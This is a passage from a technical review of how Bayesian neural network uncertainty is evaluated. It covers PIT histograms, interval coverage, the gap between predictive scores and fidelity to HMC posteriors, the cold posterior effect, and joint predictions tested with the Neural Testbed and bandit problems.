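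If the forecasts are correct and the outcomes continuous, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 10% of them in each tenth of the range. Their histogram shows what kind of error a model makes. If the predicted standard deviation is half what it should be, 26% of the values fall in the lowest tenth and 26% in the highest, so the histogram is U-shaped. If it is twice what it should be, only 0.5% fall in each of those tenths, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. A slope means the predictions are too high or too low on average.

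An outcome lies in the central 95% interval when its PIT value is between 0.025 and 0.975, so the histogram shows the coverage of every central interval. It also fails to detect the same problems as coverage does. Forecasting the overall distribution of past temperatures every day gives a flat histogram, and errors on calm and stormy days can partly cancel when the histogram combines them.

### What Bayes' rule guarantees

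Bayes' rule guarantees coverage when the data come from the model itself. Suppose a computer draws the true weights from the model's prior, then uses the network with those weights to generate the training data and a new outcome. Given the training data, the new outcome's distribution is exactly the posterior predictive distribution, so a 95% interval from that distribution contains the outcome with 95% probability. This holds for every possible training set, and therefore also on average over many repetitions.

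The guarantee requires the truths to come from the prior, the likelihood to be right and the posterior to be exact. It also doesn't apply to one fixed truth. Suppose a model has to learn a single number, the average outcome. Its prior is a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there is one training observation. The posterior predictive mean is half the observation, because the prior pulls it towards 0, and the 95% prediction interval extends 2.40 either side. Repeating the experiment with the same true average gives the following coverage:

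| True average | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 79% |

The coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over true values drawn from the prior, because values as extreme as 3 are rare. But when the true average is 3, the coverage is 79% over repeated experiments. In simple models, this problem fades as the training set grows. That helps little with a BNN, which often has more weights than training points. The 95% figure also depends on drawing the truth from the prior, and no one believes that real house prices come from a network with random Gaussian weights.

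If the likelihood is wrong, more data may not improve calibration. Suppose a model of the calm and stormy days uses the same noise level for every day. With unlimited data, its estimated standard deviation settles at about 2.24 degrees, the best-fitting single value. Even with the exact posterior, its 95% intervals then cover 93% of outcomes overall and 86% on stormy days.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze et al., 2025) defines a calibrated 95% interval as one that contains 95% of outcomes drawn from the model's own posterior predictive distribution. By that definition, intervals from the exact posterior are always calibrated, even if the model is badly wrong. The paper's experiments instead measure how often the intervals contain real test outcomes, which is a harder test and the one that matters to users.

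### Good predictions with bad intervals

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, measured coverage against a 95% target on four artificial regression problems with known true functions. They compared 14 algorithms, with HMC as a reference, on networks of 2,651 to 20,501 weights. For most methods they tried ten step sizes, which control how far the weights move at each update. They generated 500 training sets per problem so they could average coverage over training sets as well as test points.

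In the first problem, the test inputs come from the same range as the training inputs. In the fourth problem, many test inputs lie in gaps between the training inputs or beyond them. The table shows each method at its most accurate step size. Fit is the share of the variance that the mean prediction explains, so 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means the prediction is no better than always predicting the average.

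| Method | Problem 1: fit | Problem 1: coverage | Problem 4: fit | Problem 4: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 88% | 0.93 | 20% |
| SWAG | 0.99 | 3% | 0.86 | 54% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (10% of units off) | 0.98 | 83% | 0.85 | 23% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling (basic version) | 0.96 | 71% | 0.79 | 19% |

SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in ordinary training. On the first problem, its predictions were as accurate as any other method's, but its intervals contained the target only 3% of the time, and changing the step size never raised this above 20%. The Laplace approximation had a fit of 0.99, but its intervals were too wide, containing the target 99% of the time. Ranking the methods by squared error would not have revealed either problem, because squared error measures only the accuracy of point predictions.

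The intervals seem to be for the underlying function rather than for noisy outcomes, although the paper defines coverage in terms of outcomes. The noise in the first problem meant that no model could explain more than about 96% of the variance in noisy outcomes, yet several reached 99%. If the intervals are for the function, SWAG's 3% coverage means that its sampled networks agreed far too closely with one another. Prediction intervals that included the noise would have had much better coverage and could have hidden this fault.

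A different step size often improved coverage. The deep ensemble reached 95% on the first problem with no loss of accuracy, but its best coverage on the fourth was 41%. The only method that came near 95% on the fourth problem was a sampler that rescales its steps, and its predictions were thousands of times worse than always guessing the average. In practice there is only one training set, so the step size can't be chosen by its coverage over 500. Staber and Da Veiga found that coverage measured with a single training set could be close to 95% by luck when the average coverage across training sets was far lower, and they suggest resampling the training data to check.

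In the fourth problem, the true function is a network with weights drawn from the same Gaussian that the models use as their prior, so the guarantee's conditions on the prior and the network are met. The guarantee applies to the average over many such functions, and this is only one, so exact inference might also have missed 95% coverage. Still, four quite different approximations gave coverage of only 19% to 54%, so the approximations are probably the main cause of the shortfall.

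### Sampling against deep ensembles

Sommer and colleagues tested whether better sampling improves calibration on real data. Their method, MILE, trains a deep ensemble of 12 small networks and then starts a sampler from each one, so comparing it with the plain ensemble shows the effect of sampling. They measured the coverage of 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% intervals on six standard regression datasets. The calibration error is the root mean squared difference between the nominal and actual coverage, averaged over three random splits of the data.

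| Dataset | Deep ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| Bike sharing | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| Concrete | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Energy | 0.215 | 0.061 |
| Protein | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Yacht | 0.253 | 0.133 |

MILE was clearly better on three datasets and about level on the other three. Chance inflates this measure, as it does ECE. The yacht data has only about 62 test cases per split, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of around 0.05. With over 9,000 test cases for the protein data, chance would account for less than 0.01 of the error, so both methods are miscalibrated there.

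On the protein data, the ensemble's intervals were too narrow, while MILE's were slightly too wide. Their errors, 0.054 and 0.057, are nearly equal and do not show this difference, though many users would prefer intervals that are slightly too wide. On the bike-sharing data, it was the ensemble's intervals that were too wide.

Methods with similar calibration also differed in how well they predicted. On the airfoil data, MILE's calibration error was slightly higher than the ensemble's, but its RMSE was a third lower (0.206 against 0.309). Its log score was 0.612 against 0.024, which means it gave the observed outcomes about 1.8 times as much density, by the geometric mean. These results support the claim that sampling can improve calibration on some datasets for networks with two layers of 16 units, but not the general claim that BNNs are better calibrated.

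## Good predictions and faithful inference are different things

Log scores, calibration errors and coverage all measure how well a BNN's predictions match real outcomes. Someone who designs a new approximation usually also wants to know how close it comes to the exact Bayesian answer. A better log score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate posterior, as Deshpande and colleagues show with small examples, but many researchers assume it does and use the log score for both purposes. Deshpande and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers that compare approximations this way.

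### Three distances

An approximation can be far from its target in three ways:

| Distance | What it compares | How researchers estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| From the real outcomes | Approximate predictive distribution and the process that generated the data | Log score and other test scores |
| From the exact predictions | Approximate and exact posterior predictive distributions | Long HMC run with the same network and data |
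| From the exact posterior | Approximate and exact distributions over the weights | Exact formula in simple models, otherwise a long HMC run |

The expected log score equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the process that generates the data and the model's predictions. The exact posterior doesn't appear in that formula, so the score can't measure how far an approximate posterior is from the exact one.

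Even when a model is correct, its exact posterior can predict worse than an incorrect posterior. The earlier example model learns an average from one observation, with a prior centred on 0 and a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise. If the observation is 2, the exact posterior is centred on 1 with a variance of 0.5. A faulty algorithm that fails to shift the centre towards the prior puts it at 2, with the same variance.

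| | Expected log score, exact posterior | Expected log score, faulty posterior |
|---|---|---|
| True average is 2 | −1.79 | −1.46 |
| True average is 0 | −1.79 | −2.79 |
| Mean over plausible true averages | −1.62 | −1.96 |

The last row weights each possible true average by its exact posterior probability, and the exact posterior scores better in that row, as Bayes' rule guarantees. But a real dataset has only one true average. If that average is 2, the faulty algorithm scores better no matter how many test cases the evaluator collects.

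An approximation can also be close to the exact predictions but far from the exact posterior. In the small network with 3.7 billion equivalent settings of its weights, for example, an approximation that covers only one of each set of duplicates can reproduce the exact predictions while missing almost all of the posterior. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) makes the related point that, in variational inference, a very simple distribution over the weights can produce complicated predictions once it passes through a few wide layers.

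### When a worse posterior gets a better score

In the first example by Deshpande and colleagues, 100 data points lie around a straight line. The model correctly assumes a line but fixes the noise variance at 1, whereas the true variance rises with the input, from about 1.7 at 0 to about 2.3 at 1. The researchers started with a variational approximation that was almost identical to the exact posterior and then widened it in steps. Each step moved the approximation further from the exact posterior but improved its log score on 10,000 test points.

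The predictive variance has two parts, noise and uncertainty about the line. The model assumes too little noise, and a wide posterior compensates by overstating the uncertainty about the line. This improves the predictions but makes the inferences about the line worse. Under the exact posterior, the 95% credible interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07], so the input clearly affects the outcome. Under the approximation with the best log score, the interval is [−0.29, 1.99], about five times as wide, and a researcher would conclude that there may be no effect.

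The same thing happened with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training. The researchers used a straight line to model 500 points that follow a curve. They ran SWAG with five step sizes and compared the log scores, as someone tuning the method might. The largest step size scored best but gave the worst approximation of the posterior. Its interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], while the exact interval was [−1.96, −1.79].

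Both models are misspecified, but a third example uses the correct model with only ten data points. Two of the widened approximations scored better than the exact posterior by more than chance could explain. With so little data, the exact posterior was centred away from the true weights, and widening it put more probability near them. Widening it further eventually lowered the score.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that this last problem should disappear as the data grow, because the posterior of a correct model concentrates on the true weights and its predictions converge to the real process. Deshpande and colleagues accept the argument but think it matters little in practice. They repeat that real models are misspecified, and add that a researcher with enough data to be certain of the weights has little reason to use Bayesian inference.

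### Ten methods against HMC

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They compared ten methods with HMC on problems small enough to plot. For regression, they used networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. In their first dataset, the outcomes follow a smooth cubic curve, and no training inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the second, the curve oscillates, and only two of the 82 training inputs lie in the middle third of the range. They chose the first dataset so that the BNN would be more uncertain than the data warranted, and the second so that its uncertainty would be about right.

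The table shows HMC and six of the ten methods. Probabilistic backpropagation passes means and variances through the network layer by layer instead of sampling. Width and coverage refer to 95% prediction intervals.

| Method | Gap data: log score | Gap data: width | Matched data: log score | Matched data: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% |
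| Deep ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | −5.99 | 60% |
| Variational inference (independent Gaussians) | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling (basic) | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 75% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling (with momentum) | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% |

Probabilistic backpropagation has the best score on the gap data and by far the worst on the matched data. On both, it makes the mistake of including almost no uncertainty about the curve. Its intervals have average widths of 2.01 on the gap data and 0.81 on the matched data, while intervals that included only the noise would have widths of 1.96 and 0.78. The narrow intervals didn't hurt its score on the gap data, because its curve happened to pass through the gap in the right place. On the matched data, they led to a poor log score because its RMSE was 2.92, about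 15 times the standard deviation of the noise.

HMC was much less certain inside the gap, which is correct for this prior and network because many different curves fit the training data. It scored worse because the true curve was one of the simplest. The test outcomes on the gap data also seem to be free of noise, since every method's intervals contained all of them and no forecast could average better than −0.73 on noisy outcomes. The lack of noise makes wide intervals look somewhat worse than they would in practice, but HMC would probably have trailed on noisy outcomes too.

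Yao and colleagues conclude that test scores reflect both whether the model suits the data and whether the algorithm has computed the model's posterior. They propose testing algorithms on artificial data for which HMC is known to predict well, so that a good score is at least some evidence of a good approximation. The matched data come close to this, although even HMC covers only 86% of outcomes there. Scores on these data still rank the approximations imperfectly. The sampler with momentum scores slightly better than HMC (within the margin of error), although its intervals are nearly 50% wider. Black-box alpha has a better log score than the deep ensemble, −5.41 against −6.65, although its RMSE is twice as large and its intervals are more than four times as wide.

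Accuracy was no better as a guide. In a matched two-class task, a variational method that models dependence between weights was the most accurate (86%, against 83% for HMC) but had the worst log score (−2.36, against −0.34 for HMC).

### An HMC reference for a modern network

A network with 50 hidden units may behave differently from the ones people use. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* made the same kind of comparison with a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers spread 40,960 training images evenly over 512 TPUs. Each sample took about an hour and 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. The three chains took about 61 million passes through the training data in total, compared with 25,000 for the deep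 ensemble of 50 networks.

To check convergence, they compared the variance of the pooled chains with the average variance within a chain. A ratio near 1 means that one chain varies almost as much as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights, but it was much higher for some, so the chains were clearly exploring different regions of the weights. Some of this difference is harmless, because chains can settle around different weights that give the same predictions.

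The study found no evidence that the predictions had failed to converge, but the three chains would also agree with one another if they had all missed the same region of the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer regard the usual diagnostics as a weak point of the whole field. The diagnostics are uninformative for weights because of the duplicates, and for predictions they can favour samplers whose chains are misleadingly alike.

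The researchers then measured how closely methods that need less computation matched HMC. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC predict the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, averaged over images. If HMC gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and another method gives them 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the two agree on the label but have a total variation of 0.20.

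| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
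| Stochastic-gradient sampling (basic) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling (momentum, cyclical steps) | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

In the top row, HMC chains disagree with each other on 6% of the images, so no method could be expected to agree with HMC on much more than 94%. The deep ensemble is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than a single HMC chain, but it chooses a different label from HMC on 8.5% of the images. The distinction between good predictions and faithful inference is clearer in another version of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, where the methods that need less computation were trained on all 50,000 images. Basic stochastic-gradient sampling and an ensemble of ten networks matched HMC on accuracy, log score and calibration, but their predictive distributions still differed from HMC's.

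Ensembles came closer to HMC than variational inference did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument that ensembles are a reasonable Bayesian approximation. It is safer to treat ensembles and basic stochastic-gradient sampling as about equally close to HMC. The HMC study reports that ensembles did better on total variation, but its own figures are 0.115 for ensembles and 0.110 for sampling, where lower is closer.

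Methods that matched HMC more closely weren't necessarily better calibrated either. HMC was underconfident on CIFAR-10, and the best-calibrated methods, the deep ensemble and variational inference, were more confident than HMC. Two of the samplers came closer to HMC's confidence and so shared much of its miscalibration.

### Corrupted images

On clean images, methods that resembled HMC were usually more accurate. This pattern did not hold on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. HMC's accuracy there averaged 70.9%, about 6 points below the ensemble and 8 below basic stochastic-gradient sampling. The sampler with cyclical steps was closer to HMC than the basic sampler was, but less accurate. A variant that also rescales its steps agreed with HMC more often than the basic sampler did, but its accuracy was only 73.4%.

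Part of the reason is probably that Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged for weights that the data don't constrain. Suppose a hundred pixels are black in every training image. The weights attached to them never affect the training outputs, so their values in each sampled network are random draws from the prior. The study's prior for CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If corruption sets all hundred pixels to 1, the input to a unit in the next layer shifts by a different random amount in each sampled network, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the unused weights towards zero, so the same corruption has little effect. Few pixels are black in every photograph, but the argument also applies to patterns that rarely occur in clean images, such as speckle.

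If this is right, HMC did its job and the prior was at fault. A more exact sampler would not have helped.

The same posterior was somewhat better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. With confidence as the signal, its AUROC was 0.857 for images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other labels, and 0.881 for photographs of house numbers. The ensemble scored 0.853 on both. So whether HMC handles unusual inputs better than an ensemble depends on whether the task is to label them or only to flag them.

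### A competition for fidelity

The HMC samples made possible a contest in which entrants tried to match the HMC reference instead of the test labels. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted it in 2021. Entrants had to use the prescribed network for each dataset, since a different network would have a different posterior. According to NeurIPS (2021), the smaller track used CIFAR-10, and the larger one added retinal photographs, other medical images and regression data with gaps. The organisers published the HMC samples and the scoring script.

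*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' report on a contest in approximate inference, argues that a test score measures performance on one task, while correct inference should make a method more reliable in many settings. The contest drew hundreds of submissions, and all the winners used approximations that covered several peaks of the posterior.

By contrast, IVON, the variational method in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, so it can represent only one peak of the posterior. On CIFAR-100, an 11-million-weight network trained with IVON had an ECE of 0.021 and an NLL of 0.912, compared with 0.113 and 1.083 for ordinary training. Using only the mean of the fitted Gaussian gave an ECE of 0.152 and an NLL of 1.284, so the improvement came from averaging over the weights.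 An approximation can therefore be useful even if it can't represent the whole posterior.

### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported a result that seemed to count against exact inference altogether. As the HMC study describes it, their BNNs predicted worse than a single ordinary network unless they artificially sharpened the posterior. Sharpening raises it to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

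T is called the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. These become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the more probable setting, which is roughly the target of ordinary training. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold, and the cold posterior effect is the finding that cold posteriors predict better than the ordinary one.

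The effect is troubling because, with the right prior and likelihood and exact inference, no temperature other than 1 should predict better on average. If a colder posterior reliably predicts better, at least one of the three must be wrong.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, because a Gaussian prior on the weights might favour functions that describe photographs or text poorly. The HMC study found little support for this. At T = 1, its results were better than an ordinary network's for every prior variance it tried. On film reviews, the shape of the prior hardly affected accuracy, which was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed one.

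Inexact sampling is another possible explanation, since a low temperature could offset an approximate sampler's errors. The researchers ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log score, and slightly colder posteriors improved only the ECE. These were short runs of 40 samples from one chain, so small differences between temperatures mean little, but nothing like the original effect appeared.

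The study's leading explanation for the effect is data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each image. The effect disappeared when the researchers switched augmentation off in the code by Wenzel and colleagues. Augmentation probably makes the likelihood too weak, because the code counts one random copy of a photograph as one observation, but all the copies together carry more information than that. Lowering the temperature gives the data more weight and partly corrects the error.

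The likelihood can also be too weak without data augmentation. Suppose a dataset includes a photograph only if three people independently gave it the same label. If each person chooses that label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³, but the standard likelihood uses p. Cubing the likelihood changes it in the same way as a temperature of one third. Sommer and Rügamer now attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, rather than to a flaw in the posterior as a target.

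The HMC study calls the cold posterior effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation". That diagnosis is fair, but most image classifiers are trained with augmentation, and they may still predict better with a cold posterior. The study's HMC runs did not use augmentation because randomly augmented copies leave no clear likelihood, which HMC needs.

Cold posteriors also made HMC's predictions more robust to noisy images. Lowering the temperature T sharpens the prior along with the likelihood, so a Gaussian prior with variance s² becomes one with variance Ts². At T = 0.1, weights that the data don't constrain have about a third of their former standard deviation, so they harm predictions less when an unfamiliar pattern appears.

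In terms of the three distances, cooling moves the predictions closer to the real outcomes and away from the exact posterior of the stated model. But if the stated likelihood gives the data the wrong weight, the cold posterior may be closer to the exact posterior of a better model. A log score can show that T = 0.3 predicts better than T = 1, but not whether the prior, the likelihood or the sampler is responsible.

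### How far sampling now scales

The HMC reference is for a network of about 270,000 weights. Researchers have since sampled far larger ones with cheaper methods, and Sommer and Rügamer collect the results:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log score (higher is better) | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
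| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log score (higher is better) | −0.56 (averaged weights) | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs (higher is better) | 0.80 (single network) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 (single network) | 4.40 |

Sampling does better in three of the four rows, although only the ResNet-18 result compares it with a deep ensemble, the strongest of the alternatives. For Llama 3, sampling made unfamiliar inputs much easier to detect but made predictions on English text slightly worse.

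These results show that sampling large networks is feasible and often useful, but they don't measure how close the samples are to the exact posterior, because nobody has an HMC reference for networks of this size. Most of the samplers also omit the accept-or-reject step that corrects HMC's numerical errors. Sommer and Rügamer defend this by arguing that when steps are small, the missing correction causes smaller errors than poor starting points and too few samples do. That may well be true, but it is hard to verify without a reference. They also call better convergence checks for BNNs an open problem and propose shared collections of posterior samples as benchmarks.

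They also advise researchers to focus on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights instead of toy problems with tens of weights. Something like the 2021 HMC run is feasible only for the smallest of these networks, so for most of the others evaluators will have to rely on test scores or on comparisons between samplers that may share the same errors.

### Is the exact posterior the right target?

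One argument for faithful inference is that nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, and a method that has computed the right posterior should carry over to new situations better than one that scored well by luck. Probabilistic backpropagation ranked first on one of Yao and colleagues' datasets and last on the other, the kind of failure that a fidelity test would have caught before the second dataset existed. Fidelity also matters when the weights have a meaning, like the slope in the regression examples, because an unfaithful posterior gives wrong answers about them however well it predicts.

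Farquhar rejects fidelity as the general standard. The classical arguments for Bayesian inference imply that anything else is irrational, but they apply only to exact inference. Every practical BNN is irrational by that standard, and the arguments give no way to tell which approximations are less irrational than others. Farquhar would instead judge an approximation by how useful its decisions are on tasks that depend on particular Bayesian abilities, such as updating beliefs as new data arrive or recognising which data would be most informative. However, Farquhar found that the usual versions of these tasks include difficulties unrelated to the quality of the posterior, which can distort the comparison.

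Deshpande and colleagues add that many arguments for acting on the exact posterior assume a correct model. On the corrupted images, where that assumption fails, the most faithful method was among the least accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the competition organisers' expectation that correct inference brings reliability across many settings. That expectation is reasonable only if the prior and likelihood are also reasonable in those settings.

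For someone who only needs predictions, a deep ensemble that predicts well in the conditions of use is a better choice than a faithful sampler that doesn't. Fidelity still matters when developing methods, because it helps show what to fix in a way that test scores can't. If a method matches HMC and still predicts badly, more accurate sampling won't help, and the developer has to change the prior, the likelihood or the network. If it predicts well but is far from HMC, its good predictions may be luck, so the next test should use data where they might fail, such as inputs inside a gap in the training data where the true curve bends.

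## Predictions for several inputs together

The usual scores treat each test input separately, so they can't show whether a model's errors on different inputs tend to go in the same direction. A posterior over networks contains this information, because a network that overestimates one outcome will often overestimate similar ones too.

Suppose a BNN forecasts tomorrow's electricity use for 100 houses. For each house, the noise and the disagreement between networks each have a variance of 1, so the forecast has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose also that the networks disagree only about how cold the day will be, so a network that overestimates one house's use overestimates every other house's by the same amount. The variance of the total is then 100 from the noise plus 100² = 10,000 from the disagreement, which gives a standard deviation of about 100. Treating the 100 forecasts as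 independent would give a standard deviation of only 14. The scores for the individual houses would be the same either way, but a power company that planned using the smaller standard deviation would often run short.

### The joint prediction

A joint prediction is one distribution over the outcomes of several inputs together. For S sampled networks and n inputs, it is

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y₁ | x₁, wₛ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, wₛ)

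To calculate the joint probability of several outcomes, we multiply the probabilities that each network assigns to them, then average these products over the networks. We can multiply because the outcomes are independent once the weights are fixed. Averaging over networks creates the dependence between outcomes.

The three networks gave the blurry photograph probabilities of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.82 for dog, an average of 0.40. If two photographs look like this one but show different individual animals, the probability that both are dogs is (0.08² + 0.30² + 0.82²) / 3 = 0.256. Multiplying the averaged predictions would give only 0.40² = 0.16. If the first animal turns out to be a dog, the probability that the second is one rises from 0.40 to 0.256 / 0.40 = 0.64, because the first label is evidence for the third network. A single ordinary network can't produce this effect, since its joint prediction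 is always the product of its separate predictions.

### Two coins

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, use two coins to explain why this matters. One is known to be fair, and the other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which. The table adds a third coin, for which every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The log loss is the log score with its sign flipped, so lower is better.

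| | One head | Two heads | Ten heads | Log loss for ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/1024 | 6.93 |
| Coin that always lands the same way | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Coin with an unknown probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/11 | 2.40 |

The joint log loss can separate these three forecasts, but no score based on single flips can. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (Kirsch, Kossen and Gal, 2022) explains why with the chain rule of probability. The joint loss equals the sum of the losses from predicting the outcomes one at a time and updating by Bayes' rule after each one. For the second coin, the first flip adds 0.69 to the loss and the other nine add nothing. For the fair coin, every flip adds 0.69 because earlier flips give no information about later ones. The joint loss also penalises too much dependence. If the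 coin is really fair, ten flips almost always give a mixture of heads and tails, which has zero probability under the second forecast.

The difference affects decisions. Suppose a player chooses between the first two coins for each of ten flips and wants as many heads as possible. The best plan is to try the second coin first, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the first, which is fair. This gives 10 heads half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half, for an overall average of 7.25. Using either coin for all ten flips gives an average of 5.

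Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the contrast with single-input predictions in two theorems. The first is that perfect single-input predictions can lead to choices no better than random ones. In a small version of the proof's example, someone bets on two flips of the second coin and wins a prize if exactly one bet is right. Betting on heads once and tails once always wins. But multiplying the single-flip probabilities gives every pair of bets a 50% chance of winning, so a bettor who relies on them has no reason to prefer that pair, and a random choice wins only half the time. The gap is smaller in the proof's version for more outcomes. With ten outcomes, a random choice earns 0.9 on average and the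 best choice earns 1.

The second theorem limits how much a decision-maker can lose by relying on an approximate joint prediction. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the expected loss of reward is at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximate joint prediction from the exact one. A divergence of 0.02 therefore guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.2, whatever the decision. When the divergence is above 0.5, the bound is no longer useful because it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

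### The Neural Testbed

The Neural Testbed is a benchmark that tests joint predictions on artificial data. For each problem, the software draws a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units. This network gives each point in a plane a probability for each of two labels, and the software draws the point's label from those probabilities. The problems cover three noise levels and training sets of 1 to 1,000 points.

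The researchers know the network that produced the labels, so they can estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. They do this for one input at a time and for ten inputs together. Even exact Bayesian inference would not reduce the divergence to zero, because a limited training set can't fully identify the true network.

The seven methods compared include Bayes by Backprop, which is variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Another is a hypermodel, which turns random numbers into weights for a network, so each draw gives a different network. A third, the "ensemble with prior functions", adds a different fixed random network to each member. The trained part of each member learns to compensate for its random network near the training data. Elsewhere the random networks still differ, so the members disagree.

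| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
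| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first three measures hardly distinguish the methods, but the ten-input loss divides them into two groups. Deep ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop do about as well as a single network, and the other three do much better. If the sampler's predictions for each input were multiplied, its single-input loss would imply a ten-input loss of about 1.22. Its actual loss is 0.947, so the dependence it predicts between labels lowers the loss by about 0.27. The same calculation for the single network gives 1.29, but the reported loss is 1.367. The two should be equal, so the estimates probably contain some sampling error, but much less than the gap between the groups.

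The true networks come from a known distribution, so predicting the data well and following Bayes' rule are the same goal here. The sampler does best, which is reassuring because it approaches the exact posterior given enough computation. But it needs orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods, even on these small problems.

The plain ensemble's result qualifies the argument that ensembles are good Bayesian approximations. The comparisons with HMC described earlier tested predictions for one input at a time, and an ensemble can do well on those but still misjudge how outcomes for different inputs depend on each other. When Osband and colleagues plotted individual members, the boundaries between classes were similar across the plain ensemble, and adding prior functions made them much more varied. The benefit appeared mainly with small training sets, and for points in a plane,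 100 examples was already a large set.

The experiment favours the methods that did well. The prior functions in the ensemble came from exactly the same distribution as the true networks, an advantage nobody has with real data. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions, though not the sampler that beat them.

The researchers also chose each method's settings to minimise the single-input loss plus a tenth of the ten-input loss. This could have made some methods slightly less accurate or less well calibrated, and they suggest it as one reason why the usual calibration gains of Bayesian methods did not appear. But it doesn't explain the plain ensemble's poor joint predictions, because they chose the ensemble's settings partly to improve those predictions.

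Changing the random networks that generate the data made little difference to the joint results. With seven activation functions and layers of 5 to 100 units, the methods' losses on ten inputs together remained highly correlated between settings. Their losses on single inputs were sometimes negatively correlated.

### Bandit problems

In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action, so it has to balance using the best action found so far against trying others that might be better. Osband and colleagues created problems with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, and used random networks to set the chance of a reward. At each of 50,000 steps, the program sampled one network, chose the action that this network rated highest, and learned from the result. With this strategy, called Thompson sampling, the program tries uncertain actions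 only if the sampled networks disagree about them.

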